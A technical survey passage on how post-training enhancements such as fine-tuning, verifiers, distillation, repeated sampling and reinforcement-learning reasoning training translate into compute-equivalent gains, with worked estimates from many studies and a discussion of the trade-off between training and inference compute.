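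Fine-tuning can still greatly improve how more recent models perform on a narrow task. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) describes fine-tuning three Qwen2.5-Coder models on 8,454 programs to identify which functions in a program call which others. The score, F1, combines the share of true calls a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

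| Model size (billions of weights) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 65.1 |
| 7 | 27.1 | 68.4 |
| 32 | 46.6 | 71.2 |

After fine-tuning, the smallest model scored higher than the largest model did before fine-tuning. If all three models were trained on the same number of tokens, the smallest model's CEG is at least 21. Under the same assumption, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 28 points to the scores before fine-tuning, and the straight-line formula gives CEGs of roughly 100 for the smallest model, 30 for the middle one and 8 for the largest. All three estimates extend the line beyond the highest score before fine-tuning.

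Much of the gain came from learning what the benchmark counts as a correct answer. The small models mostly made what the benchmark's developers call bookkeeping errors, which the training examples corrected. The larger models' remaining errors came more from failing to understand the program, and a few thousand examples did little to reduce them. A CEG of 100 on this task therefore does not mean that the small model understands code as well as a plain model trained with 100 times the compute.

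In a larger controlled study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models on data from four business customers. They measured improvement as a reduction in loss and did not report a CEG. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, achieved a median of 98 percent of the improvement from training all the weights. Converting these results into compute would be risky because lower loss went with better output for a given model, dataset and training method, but not across model families. Repeated passes over the same data also made the models worse at following general instructions, a decline that a CEG for the customer's task would not measure.

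### Choosing among answers

OpenAI trained a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions, by having a language model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 GSM8K problems and then fine-tuning that model to predict which were correct. With the verifier choosing among 100 answers, a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion that OpenAI had fine-tuned to answer directly. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute. The smaller system used about 200 times its usual inference compute, so the CEG of 26 includes the benefit of writing 100 solutions as well as rating them.

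An ordinary verifier learns from whether the final answer is right, so it also learns to score faulty reasoning highly when it reaches the right answer by luck. Process supervision instead trains the verifier on people's judgments of every step, which raised the score on MATH by about 8 percentage points.

To convert the 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues used two models with ordinary verifiers. The smaller model scored 52 percent. The larger had used roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute and scored 72 percent. A factor of 200 was therefore worth 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth 8/20 of that distance:

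CEG = 200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8.

Like the estimate of 400 on HotpotQA, this estimate uses a line through only two points, but here the improved score of 60 percent lies between the two measured scores, so the calculation does not extend the line beyond the data. It is still sensitive to small errors. An improvement of 6 points would give a CEG of about 5, and one of 10 points about 14.

### Learning from a stronger model

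The estimate of 2.5 percent for Orca's one-time compute covers only its own fine-tuning, not the training of its teachers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 250 times the 8 × 10^22 used to pretrain Orca. With a CEG of 10, a model without Orca's fine-tuning would need about 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training to match it. Training GPT-4 only to teach Orca would therefore take about 25 times as much compute as training that larger model.

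In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or would serve other purposes, and only up to a certain amount of compute for the student. They tested students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion weights. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, whereas Orca imitated written explanations.

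A student model does not always need a better teacher, so distillation is not strictly ruled out for the largest existing models. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some students outperformed their teachers, and a stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student. But with enough data or compute, distillation never achieved a lower loss than ordinary training. Orca's CEG of 10 shows how little compute a small model needs to catch up with larger ones, and gives no reason to expect a tenfold gain for the leading model.

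### Combining techniques

The largest CEGs in the survey came from combinations of enhancements, such as Minerva with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues suspected that when enhancements are used together on the same task, their combined CEG is much smaller than the product of their separate CEGs. They could not check this because few papers reported results for both the individual enhancements and the combination.

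SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, needed an answer anyway. People can go on adding enhancements to an openly released or stolen model for years, so its risks depend on the total gain. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, estimated that total by building on the survey. They first adjusted each CEG to an imagined average task. RETRO's 43, for example, became 2, because it came from text that closely resembled passages in the training data. They then combined techniques within each of the survey's five groups, using guesses about how much they overlapped. Finally, they combined the groups, from the largest gain C₀ to the smallest C₄, with the formula

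total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13.

Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before, so each further group counts for less. The 0.6 was also a guess. By late 2023, the group totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000, while multiplying them would give about 860 million. Using 0.3 instead of 0.6 reduces the total to about 1,200, and using 0.8 raises it to about 2.4 million.

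Lifland and colleagues forecast that total CEG would grow about tenfold a year, with a range of fourfold to fortyfold under other values they considered defensible. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They also doubted that growth could continue indefinitely on one model, since no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. For future work, they recommended running experiments on combinations of enhancements and mostly tracking raw performance instead of CEG.

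Fang and colleagues later ran such an experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, testing majority voting and retrieval separately and together on MMLU. Their retrieval setup included a second model that sorted the passages by relevance.

| Method | Score (%) | Points gained | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.6 | – | 1 |
| Majority voting | 75.3 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Retrieval | 77.7 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Both | 81.0 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

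The combined CEG is slightly higher than the product of the separate CEGs, 7.5, even though the combined gain in points is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, 9.8. This is possible because each point near the top of the S-curve corresponds to more compute. The CEGs are approximate because Fang and colleagues fitted the curve to their own models, and Llama was trained on far more text for its size.

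This result counts against the suspicion that combining techniques always brings sharply diminishing returns. However, the two techniques do different jobs. Retrieval supplies relevant text, and voting reduces the effect of occasional mistakes. Lifland and colleagues expected the smallest gains from combining techniques that do much the same job, such as WebGPT and RETRO, but Fang and colleagues did not test such a pair.

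## Trading training compute for inference compute

Majority voting and verifiers raise a model's score by using more compute on each question. They can also let a developer reach the same score with a smaller training run. Researchers describe this trade by holding performance fixed and asking how much more inference compute a model would need if it were trained with, for example, a tenth of the compute.

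### Equal-performance curves

Picture a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. A line through all the combinations that give the same score is an equal-performance curve. It slopes downwards because a model with more training needs less work on each task to reach that score. The steepness of the curve is the exchange rate:

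r = orders of magnitude of inference compute added / orders of magnitude of training compute saved,

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If r is 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute. If r is 2, it needs a hundred times.

The curve is roughly L-shaped, with a steady slope only in the middle. At the left end, the model has so little training compute that it almost never finds a right answer, so more inference no longer helps and the curve turns vertical. At the right end, the model already reaches the score with the least inference possible, such as one short answer. More training cannot reduce that minimum, so the curve flattens. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes the useful middle stretch as often a few orders of magnitude long.

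### From board games to language models

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, which combines a network with a search through possible moves. After training, he could set the size of the search anywhere from 1 to 512 positions. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, so r was about 1.2. Once the search was down to a single position, no further trade was possible.

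Jones had expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them. Hex is a favourable case for search because it has exact rules and a definite winner.

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson extended the question to other techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their estimates of the greatest range over which each technique can trade one kind of compute for the other. Converted from orders of magnitude into factors, they are:

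| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× | 0.6 |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× | 1 |
| Pruning (removing weights) | about 10× | about 10× | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 2 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 10× | 28× | 1.5 |

Developers normally use the first and third techniques to save inference compute by spending more on training. Repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts at the same problem, does the reverse. Villalobos and Atkinson could not give a range for chain of thought.

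They concluded that each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude if the other increases by somewhat more than one. Repeated sampling requires between one and two orders of magnitude more inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute saved. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay published by Forethought, Ord writes that multiplying inference compute by 10 often improves performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3 to 10. That factor of 3 to 10 is the CEG of the additional inference. In general, multiplying inference compute by k has a CEG of k^(1/r).

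### Repeated sampling and the need for a check

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a hundred attempts give it a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once, compared with 1 percent if its chance per attempt is 0.01 percent. A larger model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt needs about a tenth as many attempts to have the same chance of success. But extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to tell which answer is correct.

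AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, checked its programs against the example tests in each problem statement. It wrote up to a million programs per problem, discarded the roughly 99 percent that failed, and submitted ten of the rest. Davidson and colleagues found that a version with 300 million weights and a million samples outperformed one with 9 billion weights and 1,000 samples. The larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute, so taking 1,000 times as many samples had a CEG of more than 100.

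Each sample from the larger model also takes more compute, because that model has about 31 times as many weights. The small model's million samples therefore took only about 33 times as much compute as the large model's thousand. This means r is at most 1.5 when inference is measured in samples, but at most about 0.75 when it is measured in compute, which is better than one for one.

The exchange gets worse as the target score rises. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives solve rates for models with about 1 billion and 9 billion weights, the larger of which used about 17 times as much training compute. Interpolating between the larger model's results shows how many samples it would need to match the smaller one:

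| Problems solved | Samples, 1 billion weights | Samples, 9 billion weights | Smaller model's inference compute relative to the larger's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 10,000 | about 1,200 | 1.1× |
| 21.5% | 100,000 | about 6,400 | 2× |
| 24.2% | 1,000,000 | about 23,000 | 6× |

At the lowest score, the smaller model saves almost all the extra training compute and needs hardly any extra inference compute. It needs more inference compute at higher scores because each tenfold increase in samples helps the larger model more.

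The CEG of 100 depends on the tests as well as the samples. When AlphaCode picked programs at random instead of filtering them with the tests, its solve rate stayed flat however many programs it wrote. Even with filtering and a further step that grouped programs by behaviour, it solved far fewer problems than it would have with perfect selection. The gain would therefore not carry over to a task such as writing a legal opinion, where no quick test exists.

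### Easy and hard questions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared the two uses of compute under a fixed total budget. A developer can train a model with M times as many weights on the same data, which multiplies the cost of both training and answering by M. Alternatively, the developer can keep the small model and spend the same total on longer or repeated answers. The small model can then use

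M + 3 × (training tokens / inference tokens) × (M − 1)

times its usual inference compute. The 3 is the ratio between the cost of training on a token and the cost of producing one. The inference tokens are all those the model would ordinarily produce over its lifetime.

With M at 14, the allowance varies greatly with expected use:

| Inference tokens per training token | Inference compute available to the small model |
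|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times the usual amount |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

Snell and colleagues tested this on the MATH benchmark with a PaLM 2 model that they had fine-tuned either to revise its answers or to rate the steps of a solution. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often this model solved them in 2,048 attempts. They then compared the model, given extra inference compute, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer. The smaller model usually did better on easy and medium questions or when expected use was low, while the larger model usually did better on hard questions or when expected use was high. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little at any budget they tried.

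The formula for repeated attempts explains much of this pattern. When p is near zero, even 258 times as much work rarely produces a correct answer, so the equal-performance curve is nearly vertical. An exchange rate for a whole benchmark averages over questions where inference compute easily replaces training compute and questions where it barely does.

Parts of the design favoured the small model. Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each level of difficulty but did not count the compute needed to estimate that difficulty. They also gave the larger model no additional training data, so it was probably weaker than the best model that could be trained with 14 times the compute.

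### Why tokens are not compute

Tests of current models often record the number of tokens used but not the compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used such records in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

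The corrected figure happens to match Jones's exchange rate, but Jones measured compute. A token from a smaller model takes less compute, roughly in proportion to the number of weights. In compute-optimal training, the number of weights grows as about the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute then has 1/√10, or about 32 percent, as many weights, and each token costs about a third as much. The smaller model's extra inference compute is

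14.4 × 0.32 ≈ 4.6 times,

or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Counting tokens makes the exchange look about three times as expensive as it is.

That correction depends on how the developers split the training compute between weights and training tokens. If both models were trained on the same number of tokens, the one with less training compute would have a tenth of the weights and need only 1.4 times the inference compute, but it would need the full 14.4 times if both had the same number of weights. The square-root rule overestimates the difference between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, the larger one used nine times the training compute, so the rule predicts that it needs three times as much compute per token. The actual factor is about 1.4, because both models use only some of their weights for each token, 5.1 billion in the larger and 3.6 billion in the smaller.

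The GPQA figures are rough for other reasons. The token counts are totals for a whole run of the test. They come from grouping models into broad bands of training compute and drawing a line for each band through the average of its ten best scores at each token budget. The models come from different developers and dates, so better data or newer post-training could account for part of the difference.

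Long answers complicate the conversion further. To produce each new token, a model also compares it with the tokens before it, a step called attention. The total computation for attention grows with the square of the length of a single answer, so an answer 14 times as long needs about 200 times as much. Using a smaller model reduces attention less than it reduces the rest of the computation. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of memory to keep track of 32,000 tokens, while the 32-billion-weight version, more than 50 times as large, needs only 8 gigabytes.

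Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, using a measure that combines arithmetic and memory traffic. This measure reflects the time a chip takes, which is closer to what a developer pays for than a count of operations. When they counted only arithmetic, each model size was the best choice at some budget. With memory traffic included, the 14-billion-weight model beat the 4- and 8-billion-weight models even at low accuracy. Below about 14 billion weights, switching to a larger model was better than letting a small one write more. The threshold was 7 billion for another model family, so it varies between families.

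The benefit of reasoning also depends on whether questions are open-ended or multiple-choice. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights on answers from one teacher, with and without its written reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-weight model that reasoned scored 55.4 percent, slightly more than the 53.6 percent of a 14-billion-weight model that answered directly. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning made outputs 10 to 15 times as long, and a larger model that answered directly usually reached a given score with less compute. At equal inference compute, reasoning matched or beat direct answers mainly on open-ended tasks, and most clearly in models with at least 7 billion weights.

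Which of the two gpt-oss models gains more from extra tokens also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much each gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate rests on only two settings per model, but a single exchange rate between training and inference compute could not describe both benchmarks.

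The start of the curve's vertical arm is less clear. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores in every period levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. But those data pool many models, and the ones that write the most are not always the best. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, which gave the same models larger budgets, the limit appeared to come later on several benchmarks.

### Paying once and paying on every use

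Developers train a model once but run inference every time it is used, so two systems with equal scores can use very different amounts of compute in total. If both models in the GPQA example followed the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, they would have about 91 billion and 289 billion weights. Choosing the smaller one saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training but uses about 2.3 × 10^17 more FLOP each time someone runs the test. After about 40 million runs, the extra inference compute cancels the saving.

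Epoch AI worked out the cheapest balance. Let T be training compute and I the total inference compute over the model's lifetime. If a developer can cut training by one order of magnitude by adding r orders of magnitude of inference, total compute is lowest when

T = r × I.

At Jones's rate of 1.2, training should take about 55 percent of total compute, and at a rate of 2, it should take two-thirds. At a rate of 1, a developer who uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each and get the same performance with a fifth of the compute. The rule assumes that the developer can predict demand and has not reached either arm of the L.

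Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Extra inference that is too expensive for a product this year may therefore be affordable later, even though the exchange rate between training and inference compute has not changed.

The expected amount of inference also affects how a model should be trained in the first place. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a single formula to 106 small models:

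loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts at each problem. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Here, loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the right answer in k attempts. With the budgets for training and inference both fixed, a smaller model can see more training data and make more attempts.

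The best models under this formula were much smaller than the usual rule recommends. At a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, Roberts and colleagues compared models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A model with 37 million weights, trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, could make 27 attempts within the inference budget and got 49.9 percent right at least once. The best model trained by the usual rule had 455 million weights, could make about two attempts, and got 27.3 percent. The smaller models also did better on the other seven tasks, though on three of them every model scored below 2 percent. Roberts and colleagues tried fine-tuning on three tasks, and the smaller models still did better.

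Roberts and colleagues made a different comparison from Sadhukhan and colleagues, whose finding that small models make poor use of inference compute seems to contradict this result. Roberts and colleagues held training compute fixed, so their small models trained on far more data, and they left out the cost of attention. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect way to identify correct answers. All their models had fewer than a billion weights, and nobody has shown that the same balance is best for models thousands of times larger.

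Their result also complicates the CEG, which is defined using compute-optimal models. Even with the same training compute, the best model for 27 attempts differs from the best model for a single answer. Adding repeated sampling to a model trained for single answers therefore gives a lower CEG than a developer could achieve by planning for repeated sampling before training.

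## What reasoning training adds, and how much comes from longer answers

Reasoning training changes a model so that it can make good use of extra inference compute within a single long answer, whereas repeated sampling uses extra compute to generate many separate answers from an unchanged model. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from the training and how much from the longer answers.

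### How reasoning training works

The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
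3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 problems per cycle, with 16 attempts at each and up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

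The score depends on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. If checking its work or trying a second method leads to more right answers, training strengthens those habits, and the chains of thought tend to grow longer.

The first reasoning models needed little extra training compute. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model from a Chinese company, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model.

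### A compute-equivalent gain of about ten

Ho and Berg used their S-curve for OpenAI's GPT models to estimate that o1 at its highest reasoning setting had a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o on the science test GPQA Diamond. They thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their base models. Counting that extra compute would leave the CEG at 7.5 or higher.

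They repeated the calculation for other OpenAI models, for Anthropic's Claude models, and for two mathematics tests: Mock AIME, which imitates a school competition, and the hardest level of MATH. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

These figures depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model started from. Ho and Berg treated GPT-4o as the base of o1 and, less confidently, of o3. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they chose the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5. If the upgrade also included better pretraining, the CEG overstates the gain from reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so comparing the two would understate the gain.

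The gain also varies between tests in ways that are hard to predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, so the CEG there is about 1. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. On most other benchmarks, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training helps most where answers are easy to check. Most benchmark questions are of this kind, so the share of real work that gains nothing may well be higher than a tenth.

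### Dividing the credit

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. They attributed the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without thinking to training, and the further improvement with thinking to longer answers. The two improvements had roughly equal CEGs. Since CEGs multiply, an even split of a total gain of 10 is about 3.2 for each.

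But Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with extended thinking switched off, so Ord compared the models at equal length. He plotted 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote at each setting, drew a line through them, and measured how far below the line 3.5 fell. He credited that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers. The first three columns of figures below are his. The last is a rough estimate of training's share if the non-thinking mode's longer answers count as part of training.

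| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers | Training's share, counting the non-thinking mode's extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% | 34–44% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 56–67% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 27–37% |

On MATH, making answers about 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. At that rate, doubling or tripling the length adds 6 to 9 points. Ord attributes those points to longer answers, while Ho and Berg's method attributes them to training, which raises training's share of the gain on MATH from 18 percent to between 34 and 44 percent. The same calculation for GPQA Diamond assumes that answers grew tenfold. For Mock AIME, it uses a slope of about 60 points for a hundredfold increase, taken from Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025).

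Averaged over the three tests, training's share rises from 21 percent to between 39 and 50 percent, so most of the disagreement comes from how each side treats the wordier non-thinking mode.

The rest of the difference comes from the units. Ord divides up percentage points, while Ho and Berg divide up the logarithm of compute. Suppose that a base model scores 5 percent, its reasoning-trained version scores 20 percent without thinking, and the same version scores 55 percent with thinking. Training has supplied 15 of the 50 points gained, or 30 percent. But on an S-curve from 0 to 100 percent, going from 5 to 20 percent requires multiplying compute by almost the same factor as going from 20 to 55, so training and thinking each account for about half of the gain in compute terms. Near the top of the curve, training's share is smaller in compute than in percentage points. Ord accepts that his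 straight lines cannot hold near 0 or 100 percent, but reports that training's contribution at equal length is still much smaller than that of longer answers when he uses S-curves.

Neither split shows what the training or the longer answers would have achieved alone. Ord credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use chains 30 times as long, so the 28 points on MATH needed both the training and the extra tokens. His 82 percent is best read as meaning that most of the improvement is available only to users who pay for long answers. Neither analysis tested the extra tokens alone, which would require giving the base model the same number of tokens, for example through majority voting.

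The size of the total gain is also consistent with a large role for inference. At the exchange rates in the previous section, 30 times the inference compute is worth about 5 to 30 times the training compute, so a model that used the extra inference compute well could reach a CEG of 10 without any other improvement.

### Whether the extra tokens are a lasting cost

Ord is concerned about the recurring cost of long answers. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt objects that models may use more tokens simply because they are doing larger tasks. Suppose a model costs $2 to run on a one-hour task for which a person would charge $50, and its successor costs $8 to run on a four-hour task for which a person would charge $200. The cost per task has quadrupled, but both models cost 4 percent as much as the person. Greenblatt reserves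 the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising that percentage.

Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the task approaches the limit of what the model can do. With a better model, costs stay proportional up to longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs use invented data, so this remains a conjecture. Comparing how fast costs and task lengths grow would test it.

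The distinction does not overturn Ord's figures for Claude, because he compared models on the same questions. Using thirty times the tokens on the same MATH problem is inference scaling by Greenblatt's definition too. The distinction matters more for later models, whose outputs may be longer because their tasks are longer. A CEG for agents could account for this by comparing models at the same fraction of human cost instead of the same number of tokens.

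Long reasoning can also become training data. A developer can let a model work on problems at length, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them, as DeepSeek did in part with V3. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from GovAI, considers what could follow if this loop grew quickly, from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement in which each model helps to produce a better one.

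Boizard and colleagues found that models can gain some of the benefit of reasoning training while still giving short answers. When reasoning examples made up 25 to 50 percent of a shuffled training set, their models improved substantially in mathematics and still answered briefly. Above 50 percent, the models wrote long chains of thought. Developers can also discourage length directly. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta penalised its Muse Spark model for excessive reasoning tokens during reinforcement learning.

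The experiments by Boizard and colleagues also allow a rough CEG from a more controlled comparison than Ho and Berg's, because all the models learned from the same teacher. On open-ended mathematics, the models that answered directly gained about 25 points for each tenfold increase in size. If all five sizes had the same number of pretraining tokens, size stands in for pretraining compute, and the straight-line formula gives:

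| Weights (billions) | Direct answers (%) | With reasoning (%) | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 24.1 | 43.7 | 6 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 4 |
| 7 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 7 |
| 14 | 53.6 | 74.7 | 7 |

The last two values come from extending the line well beyond the highest direct score. They are close to Ho and Berg's central estimate, although the student models learned by imitating a much stronger teacher rather than through reinforcement learning.

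Boizard and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion about reasoning training. Reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times as long as direct answers, so they take more compute to train on. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-weight model that answered directly matched a 3-billion-weight reasoning model while using a fifth of the training compute. That figure covers only fine-tuning, so it suits someone choosing between free pretrained models. A developer who has to pay for pretraining would find the larger model much more expensive.

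The choice of subject matters too. After training only on mathematics, the smallest model scored 8.2 percent on general open-ended tasks if it had learned to reason and 31.8 percent if it had learned to answer directly. The CEG of reasoning training on those tasks was far below 1.

### New ability or better use of an old one

Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model has already produced, so it may be a form of elicitation, which makes good answers more frequent without adding ability. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

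Imagine a test with two problems and the following chances of success on each attempt:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | over 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only the first.

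*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when allowed one attempt, but fewer when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

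Lucky guesses could explain such results in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much less likely to work because a solution has to pass every test. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

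A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning does not. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

Later work shows that this loss of coverage is not a general rule. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts. Coverage usually fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests. Cheng and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues,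 who found that prolonged training broadened coverage, and Wen and colleagues, who found that grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison.

Cheng and colleagues sorted the Qwen model's solutions by strategy to see whether it had learned new methods. After training, the average number of strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 solutions used a faster search.

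Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that a strategy is new, because a base model that uses a strategy 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not using it in any of 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that shifting probability between existing strategies can broaden or narrow coverage at any given number of attempts. An increase in pass@1024 could therefore result from elicitation.

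*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The results show that training that includes reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. They are weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a teacher can expand that range.

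Chess makes it easier to see what reasoning training changes, because the probability a model gives each move can be measured. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often.

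A model that gives a move a 4 percent probability before reasoning training already plays it about once in 25 attempts. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take about 16,000 attempts to solve. If training raises each probability to 50 percent, one attempt in eight succeeds. For long problems, whether training elicits an ability or creates one therefore depends partly on how many attempts count as realistic.

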